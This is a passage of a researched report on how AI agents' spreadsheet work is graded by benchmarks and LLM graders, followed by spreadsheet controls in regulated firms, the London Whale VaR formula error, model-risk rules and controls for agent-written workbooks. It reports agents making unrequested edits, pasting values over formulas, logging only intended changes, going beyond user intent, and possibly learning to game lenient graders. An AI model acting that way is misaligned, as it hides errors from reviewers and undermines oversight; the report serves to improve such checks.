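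Much of the improvement may come from the extra information given to the model that wrote the improved rubrics. It had a more detailed prompt and a list of the differences between the starting workbook and the reference, which effectively gave it the answers. Somebody who asks an agent for a new forecast has no reference workbook, so the plain rubric is closer to what they could use. RubricCraft also tests each rubric on an agent's attempt and repairs faulty criteria, but with only one attempt this made little difference. The grader passed 32.7% of Astra's wrong workbooks before the repairs and 32.1% after them.

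Requiring full marks would reduce the share of wrong workbooks that pass to 12.8% with the plain rubrics and 9.0% with the improved ones. But it would also reject many nearly correct workbooks. Of those with at least 95% of their target cells right, only 49.8% got full marks with the plain rubrics and 63.4% with the improved ones.

The grader also needs the formulas' calculated results. The agents had saved their workbooks without these cached values, so the researchers recalculated copies in Excel before grading them. When they skipped this step, the grader was about twice as likely to change its verdict with the RubricCraft rubrics when it regraded the same file, and it passed 43% to 62% of Astra's wrong workbooks.

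In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's model of a bond treated the entire final payment of $15,900 as interest, which produced a gain of $15,825 instead of $825. The grader gave the workbook full marks when it had only the formulas. When it also had the calculated values, it gave 2.7 out of 4 and identified both errors.

### How often the MBABench-2.0 grader is right

Poeltl and colleagues also use GPT-5.6 Sol as a grader, and tested it in two ways. For each criterion it judges, they first made one workbook that met the criterion and one with a planted violation. The grader judged each workbook three times. It missed the violation in 11 of its 327 judgments of workbooks with violations (3.4%) and raised only one false alarm.

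Finance experts then graded 12 real workbooks made by agents, which gave 1,152 verdicts to compare with the grader's. The grader agreed with the experts on 96.4% of them but missed 11.1% of the violations the experts found. It missed real violations about three times as often as planted ones, which fits the evidence that error-finding software does better on planted errors.

The workbooks met most of the criteria, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed with the experts about 81% of the time. This makes the actual grader's 96.4% agreement less impressive than it sounds. The published rates imply that it missed about 25 of the roughly 220 violations the experts found.

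The missed violations make the benchmark's pass rates too high. To pass, a workbook may break no more than two of the criteria that Poeltl and colleagues rate "highly important". If it breaks three, the grader catches all of them only about 70% of the time (0.889 × 0.889 × 0.889). False alarms on other criteria offset some of the misses, but if the grader's errors are independent, such a workbook would still pass roughly one time in six. Poeltl and colleagues accept this and describe their pass rate as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks.

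Taking the majority of several verdicts may help. In the first test, the majority of the three verdicts was right for 217 of the 218 workbooks. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, a model grades the charts, and its verdicts agreed with human experts 90.9% of the time. A majority vote of three different models raised this to 94.5%. But the experts checked only the charts made by Claude Opus 4.6. Voting also can't correct an error that most of the models make.

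### Good work that fails

A grader can also reject a good workbook because it differs from the reference. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to check a model of a company buyout and replace typed numbers with formulas where appropriate. The agent replaced a typed rate of 5.3% with a link to another sheet, where a formula added 1.8% and 3.5% to get the same rate.

The benchmark's grader compared formulas in this task, so it counted the link as an error. All 21 target cells were right, but 46 of the 4,436 other cells differed from the reference, and the workbook failed. Hasanbeig and colleagues explain only the first of the 46 differences in detail, so some of the others may have been real damage. Comparing the text of formulas catches pasted numbers but, as this case shows, also rejects equivalent formulas.

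Thirty-seven workbooks differed from the reference only in cells that the agent didn't have to change. The benchmark's grader failed all of them, while the language model failed three with the plain rubrics and one with the improved rubrics. The number that should fail is probably somewhere in between, since some unrequested changes are harmless and others are serious.

Vague instructions make this problem worse. Uniyal and colleagues gave agents requests such as "Create a scatter chart in Sheet1 using Age and BMI data", which don't say where to put the new column or chart. They analysed 1,858 failed runs, and in 486 of them (26.2%) the agent had put the result in a different place from the reference. A user might have been happy with some of these results. The house standards in MBABench-2.0 reduce the problem, because an agent doesn't lose points for breaking a convention it couldn't have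 known.

A mistake in the reference workbook is worse, because the grader then fails correct files and passes files with the same mistake. To prevent this, *SpreadsheetBench 2* had the finance professionals who tried out its tasks also inspect each reference for errors, and it dropped about 80 of roughly 400 candidate tasks.

Even so, some errors seem to have remained. Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired their rubrics a second time, using attempts by three different models. AI reviewers examined 19 of these repairs and judged the reference workbook wrong in 11 cases. All 19 involved tasks where the attempts had exposed a possible problem, so this error rate can't be applied to the full set of 259 tasks. The 11 cases are about 4% of that set, and no finance professional has confirmed them.

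These errors also make the researchers' 42.6% only a rough estimate, because some of the 133 "wrong" workbooks that passed with the plain rubrics may have been right.

If several models disagree with the reference, the reference is worth rechecking, but their agreement with each other doesn't prove that they are right. The reviewers judged that four of the 19 repairs made things worse. In at least one of those four, the repaired rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

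### Choosing and training agents on these scores

People who choose an agent by its overall score should know that a high score doesn't mean its answers are correct. Poeltl and colleagues report both an overall score out of 100 and a pass rate. An agent that returned the starting workbook unchanged would generally score about 50, because that file already meets many of the structure and formatting criteria. Correct final answers count for only about 10% of the score when all the criteria apply, so a workbook with wrong answers could still score almost 90. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 at its highest effort setting, but no agent on the leaderboard passed more than 16% of the tasks.

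A strict pass rate has the opposite weakness, because it hardly distinguishes between agents that usually fail. Hasanbeig and colleagues examined 258 pairs of workbooks. The two workbooks in each pair were for the same task, but one had a share of correct target cells at least 5 percentage points higher than the other. The benchmark's pass-or-fail grader failed both workbooks in 84.9% of the pairs. The language model graded them equally or preferred the worse one in 53.9% of the pairs when it used the plain rubrics, and in 34.1% when it used the improved rubrics.

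The rubric also affects how far apart the agents seem to be. The average grades of the best and worst of the three models differed by 10.2 percentage points with the plain rubrics and 4.9 with the improved rubrics. Most of the 10.2-point gap came from debugging tasks, where Astra scored 27 and 30 points higher than the other two with the plain rubrics. A buyer who relied on the plain rubrics might pay more for an advantage that is partly due to the grading.

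Automatic graders seem to rank agents more reliably than they score them. When Poeltl and colleagues regraded 303 workbooks with a stronger model, Fable 5.1, the scores were about two points lower on average, but the three agents that had built the workbooks stayed in the same order. Fable 5.1 also didn't favour the agent that used the same model. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the score for Opus 4.6's charts varied from 62% to 71% depending on which model graded them, while the ranking of the eight models changed only slightly. A ranking may therefore be good enough for choosing between agents, but it doesn't show what share of their workbooks is safe to use.

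There is less evidence about training. In theory, rewarding a pasted total as much as a formula gives an agent no incentive to write the formula. Hasanbeig and colleagues cite earlier research in which optimising for an imperfect measure made the true results worse, but they don't train an agent themselves.

The closest experiment is in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). After each task, the agents write reusable instructions for themselves, based on a record of what they did and how it turned out. In one version, the researchers attached some outcomes to the wrong attempts, so an agent could learn that a failed method had worked. In three others, they added distractions to the instructions, added distractions to the source material, or deleted parts of the record.

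With accurate records, learning raised the agents' average score on six benchmarks, including *SpreadsheetBench*, by 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points. With each kind of noise, the agents kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that improvement, so a gain of 4 points would shrink to between 1.0 and 1.7.

This shows that agents can learn less when their feedback is unreliable. Yu and colleagues mixed up outcomes at random, whereas a lenient grader that compares only values would reward pasted totals every time. That could be more harmful, because the agent might learn to paste values, but the experiment didn't test this.

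### A better grading procedure

A grader can combine the checks above so that each covers some of the others' gaps:

1. **Recalculate.** Make a copy of the delivered file, recalculate it in Excel and grade the copy.
2. **Compare the values.** Compare the target cells with the reference, with no more tolerance than rounding requires.
3. **Check the formulas.** Confirm that every figure that should be calculated has a formula, and follow its references back to the inputs.
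4. **Change the inputs.** Make the same changes in the delivered workbook and the reference, recalculate both and compare the results. Change every important input at least once, including the first and last entries in each list.
5. **Compare the rest of the file.** Check the other entries, formulas and sheet settings against the starting workbook. If a formula has changed but gives the same results in step 4, ask a person to look at it instead of failing the file automatically.
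6. **Use a language model for the rest.** Have it judge labels, notes and other matters that the first five steps can't cover, and take a majority vote.

Suppose an agent replaces the sum in D14 with =SUMPRODUCT(B2:B13,C2:C13), which multiplies each month's units by its price and adds up the results. The formula's text differs from the reference, but it correctly gives $12,000 with the original inputs and $13,750 with a price of $11 and 150 units in December. The first four steps would pass it. If the ranges stopped at row 12, they would leave out December, and the formula would fail the value comparison. If December was also blank in the original inputs, the value comparison would miss the error, but the test with new inputs would catch it.

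Step 4 works only if the grader can find the inputs. This is easy when the starting workbook contains them and the agent must not move them. If the agent designs its own layout, the instructions must specify where to put the inputs or what to name them.

A company usually has no reference workbook for new work, but it can still use most of the procedure. A control total can replace some of the comparisons in step 2. In step 4, the reviewer can calculate a few expected results by hand, such as the extra $500 of revenue when March's units rise to 150.

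The grader needs testing too. For the sales workbook, four files would be a good start:

| Test file | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The reference workbook | Pass |
| The starting workbook, unchanged | Fail |
| The reference with 12000 typed over the total | Fail |
| A correct workbook with different formulas | Pass |

These files can reveal a badly designed rule, but experts should also grade a sample of real workbooks without knowing the grader's verdicts. They should then count the faults the grader missed and the correct work it rejected. If they disagree with the grader about a value, they should check the reference workbook before deciding which of them is wrong.

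## Controls on spreadsheets in regulated firms

Banks, insurers and listed companies have rules to make sure that spreadsheets are checked. The rules cover which spreadsheets staff must check, who checks them and what happens before a new version goes into use.

These rules usually fall under end-user computing, meaning spreadsheets and similar tools that staff build themselves, outside the IT department's development process. If the IT department writes a program to calculate bonuses, somebody will normally test it before anyone gets paid, but a manager can build the same calculation in Excel and use it that afternoon without anyone testing it.

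### Eight common controls

Suppose the company with the sales workbook is listed on a stock exchange, and the workbook's total goes into its published accounts.

The company keeps an **inventory** of the spreadsheets it relies on. This can stop people from using the wrong file, though it can't correct a formula. If one copy of a workbook has the old price of $9 and another has $10, people can check the inventory to see which copy is official.

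The firm rates each spreadsheet by the harm an error in it could do, and checks the high-rated ones more thoroughly. The rating doesn't find errors, but it determines whether anyone will look for one, such as a total that leaves out the last rows. It has to account for where the figures will be used next, because an error in a small workbook can carry over into a large one.

One person, the named owner, is responsible for the workbook. The owner should notice when an assumption goes out of date, such as a price that rose in January, and can explain oddities, such as a sum formula that ends in "+1000".

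If a firm locks the formula cells in a spreadsheet, a user can't accidentally type a number over a formula. But Excel enforces the lock, so an agent that edits the file with a library such as openpyxl can still change those cells. To keep an agent out, the firm has to restrict access to the file itself.

Keeping every earlier version of the file lets a reviewer compare it before and after an edit, which would show that August's price had changed or that fourteen formulas had become fixed values. The reviewer could also restore the formulas from an earlier version.

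Change approval requires a second person to agree to each change before the new version goes into use. This can stop unrequested changes if the approver sees a list of what actually changed. An approver who reads only the summary "updated March sales" will also approve an August price that the agent changed by mistake.

In **independent testing**, somebody who didn't build the workbook reads its formulas and recalculates its main figures. Of the eight controls, only this one is likely to find a sum that has always left out December, or a model that has never included refunds. But people who search a spreadsheet for errors find only about 60% of them.

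**Periodic review.** The owner and a tester review the workbook again about once a year because some errors appear only after the first test. A typed tax rate becomes wrong when the rate changes, and a total can become incomplete when somebody adds a product below it.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Bruno Iksil, a trader in the bank's Chief Investment Office, had built positions so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale.

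The bank limited the office's risk partly through a measure called value at risk, or VaR. A daily VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means the portfolio should lose more than $100 million on only about one trading day in twenty. According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office exceeded its VaR limit on four consecutive days in January 2012. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR seemed to halve immediately.

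The bank's task force published a report on the losses in January 2013. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the report's description of the new model as "a series of Excel spreadsheets" that had to be completed by copying and pasting data from one to another. The person who built the model reported to a trader. On 23 January 2012, a week before the bank switched to the model, that trader emailed him to "keep the pressure on" its reviewers.

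One of the formulas was also wrong, which lowered the VaR (Treasury & Risk, 2013). It was supposed to divide the change in certain rates by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, also describes this error. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the change is 2 points and the average is 5, so the answer should be 2 / 5, or 40%. The spreadsheet would give 2 / 10, or 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halves every change and makes the market look half as volatile as it is.

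Error-finding software would probably have missed this error if every row had the same wrong formula. Recalculating a single row by hand would have revealed it. Comparing the VaR with the portfolio's daily results would also have revealed it, but more slowly. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the VaR is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in twenty.

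The task force did not attribute the whole drop in VaR to the formula error, although both involve a factor of two. It said that it was unclear how much the error had lowered the VaR, because the error may not have affected every instrument and other effects would have partly offset it. The office had also changed its method, which may have caused some of the drop.

### How much of the loss was the spreadsheet's fault

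*Is Excel the most dangerous piece of software in the world?* (Hern, 2013) overstates the spreadsheet's role by repeating the popular claim that Excel was partly to blame for losses of up to $9 billion. The claim is overstated even with the lower figure of $6 billion, because the value-at-risk (VaR) model measured risk and didn't choose or place any trades.

The losses came from the traders' positions. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* explains that the traders needed to reduce their risk, but instead of selling what they held, they added new positions meant to offset that risk. A US Senate investigation reported in March 2013 that the face value of the portfolio's contracts roughly tripled in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

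The spreadsheet error was probably a minor cause of the loss. The office had already gone over its VaR limit in January, and the bank responded by letting it use a different model. According to the case study, the traders and their managers also disregarded several other risk measures and limits that quarter. A correct VaR might have put the office back over its limit in February, while the portfolio was still growing, but they would probably have ignored that warning too.

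The case is more useful as an example of weak review than of a missing control, because the bank had a group that reviewed models and the new model went through it. Forensic Legibility argues that the bank shouldn't have let the office start a change to the measure that determined whether the office was within its limit. The reviewers considered whether the new method was defensible, but apparently gave little weight to who wanted it and why.

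### When a spreadsheet counts as a model

In the United States, the main guidance for banks on model risk used to be SR 11-7, a 2011 letter. It defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates, a definition broad enough to include many spreadsheets.

The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers only "complex" methods, drops the word "mathematical", and excludes simple arithmetic "such as those found within spreadsheets". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The VaR workbook would still be a model, whatever program it ran in, but the sales workbook isn't one because it only multiplies and adds.

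Valuations are harder to classify. A workbook that discounts ten years of a company's cash flows to a present value applies financial theory, but the guidance doesn't define how complicated it must be to count as complex, and a bank has less work to do if it decides the workbook isn't. The exclusion applies regardless of what an error would cost, so a simple sum that feeds a billion-dollar decision is outside the guidance. If the sum feeds a model, however, the bank should still check it, because the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk.

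For models that do count, the guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. These reviewers should normally validate a model before anyone uses it, and the bank should later compare its output with actual outcomes. If there is no time to validate a model first, the bank should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. This advice would have been relevant to the VaR workbook, which was rushed into use.

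The guidance is not compulsory and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the other two regulators, confirms that a bank won't face criticism just for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

The UK's equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model is close to the old American one and still includes mathematical methods. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying some of the same controls to complex rule-based calculations that aren't models but matter to business decisions. A complicated spreadsheet is therefore more likely to be covered in the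 UK than in the US.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to assess their internal control over financial reporting every year, and larger ones must also get an auditor's opinion on it. A spreadsheet matters for this assessment if it could cause a significant error in the accounts, however simple it is. A company may have to report a "material weakness" even if every figure is right, because the test is whether its controls leave a reasonable possibility of a material error.

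Here is how the three sets of rules would probably treat four spreadsheets at a large bank listed in New York with a British subsidiary that SS1/23 covers:

| Spreadsheet | US guidance of 2026 | SS1/23 | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales workbook, used only for planning | Not a model | Not a model | Outside |
| Sales workbook, with its total in the accounts | Not a model | Not a model | Covered if an error could be material |
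| VaR workbook | Model | Model | Covered by the rules on disclosure if the bank publishes the figure |
| Complicated fee rules, with no statistical or financial theory | Not a model | Bank should consider some controls | Covered if the fees could materially affect the accounts |

Companies must also evaluate every quarter whether their disclosure controls are effective. On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan revealed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April. Its quarterly report that day stated that its disclosure controls were effective, according to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Two months later, the bank cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because of doubts about how the traders had valued their positions. This correction concerned the valuations and not the VaR formula, but it shows that a signed statement that controls are effective can be unreliable.

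### Workbooks that agents write

The American guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. It leaves each bank to work out suitable controls, and the OCC said in April 2026 that the regulators planned to request information about how banks use such systems. The exclusion probably applies to the agent but not to what it builds. A VaR workbook written by an agent still turns data into estimates by a complex statistical method, so it should count as a model just as it would if a person had written it.

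Other regulators have addressed agents more directly, though not the spreadsheets they produce. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider tracking what agents do and deciding where a person has to be involved. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that cover agents and would have financial firms keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess the risk of each. These measures are largely the same as the controls on spreadsheets, applied to agents.

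The owner of a workbook that an agent wrote should be the person who uses its figures or asked for it. The agent can't be the owner because it won't be available next year to explain the formulas, and nobody can hold it responsible. Since the owner didn't write the formulas, a firm could reasonably require them to explain the main ones to a colleague before the workbook goes into use.

**The change log.** A log for an agent needs more detail than one for a person, because the firm can't ask the agent afterwards what it had in mind. Suppose an agent corrects March's units and also changes August's price. A useful entry would look like this:

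| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request, word for word | "March was 150 units, not 100." |
| Who asked | Sales manager |
| What did the work | Name and version of the model and the harness |
| Files it read | Sales workbook, March invoices |
| Entries and formulas changed | B4 from 100 to 150; C9 from $10 to $9 |
| Effect on the main result | Annual revenue from $12,000 to $12,400 |
| Outcome | Rejected by the finance manager, because nobody asked for the change to C9 |

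A script should fill in the two rows about changes by comparing the files, because an agent may list only the changes it meant to make. Recording the exact request lets a reviewer check whether the agent misread it.

**Instructing and approving.** One person can both instruct the agent and approve the result if the workbook is low-rated. A high-rated workbook needs two people, even if the agent produced it in ten minutes. The person who gave the instructions should check that the result answers the question, but somebody else should test and approve it, because the person who asked may want a particular answer. They can also keep asking the agent for new versions until they get one they like, which used to take a modeller several weeks and some pressure on the reviewers.

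A second agent could do some of the testing, but it makes a poor approver. Even if it has the expertise that effective challenge requires, it may share the first agent's misreadings, and it has no standing in the firm unless the firm's process lets its objection block the file.

At the speed of Panko's students, one person needs about 15 hours to inspect a model with 400 distinct formulas. If a department's agents produce 20 such models a week, inspecting them all takes 300 hours, which is full-time work for more than seven people. Few firms will pay for that, and a reviewer expected to do it alone will start approving files without reading them.

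Checking a random sample of workbooks measures the quality of the agents' work but leaves most of the faulty workbooks uncorrected. Suppose 10 of 200 workbooks contain one error each, and a reviewer inspects 20. The sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one faulty workbook, so it may well reveal that something is wrong with the process. But on average it includes only one of the ten. If the reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing the error, an average of more than nine faulty workbooks will go into use uncorrected.

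A firm can check more workbooks by reducing what people have to read. It can run automatic comparisons and control totals on every file, and save full inspections for the high-rated ones. It can also have experts test a template once and let agents change only the inputs. A script can then confirm that the formulas still match the approved version, so the reviewer checks only the new inputs and whether the template suits the task. If neither measure is enough, the firm has to let agents build fewer important workbooks, or it will end up using some that nobody has checked.

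### Whether the controls find errors

There is very little evidence that these controls reduce errors. No published study seems to have compared error rates in similar firms with and without them, or in one firm before and after it introduced them. In the smaller audit by Powell and colleagues, important workbooks didn't seem to have fewer errors than others, which is discouraging if firms control those workbooks more strictly. Only one firm had no errors, and the study was too small to show what it did right.

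The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, reviewed the six largest audit firms in 2025 and found that they didn't formally monitor how automated tools, including AI, affected the quality of their audits.

Critics argue that such controls are better at producing paperwork than at finding mistakes. Of the eight controls above, only testing and review require anyone to examine the formulas, and they are also the slowest and most expensive. A firm short of time can complete its inventory, assign every owner and collect every signature while testing almost nothing, and an inspector who looks only at the records would think its controls were good. JPMorgan, for example, had reviewers, an approval process and quarterly statements. Under the revised American guidance, good validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on how a bank organises it, which partly supports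 the critics.

This is a good argument against treating records as proof that a workbook is right, but it doesn't justify abolishing them. A reviewer can't compare two versions of a file if nobody kept the first, or test a workbook that nobody knows about. Records are worth keeping when they lead somebody to do a test, and a firm could drop many of those that don't.

A firm could also test its controls by planting errors in copies of its own workbooks, such as a typed number replacing a sum formula or a price change nobody requested. It could then send the copies through the normal approval process and count how many errors go undetected. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the test would probably overstate how well the controls work, but it would still be better evidence than a complete set of approval signatures.
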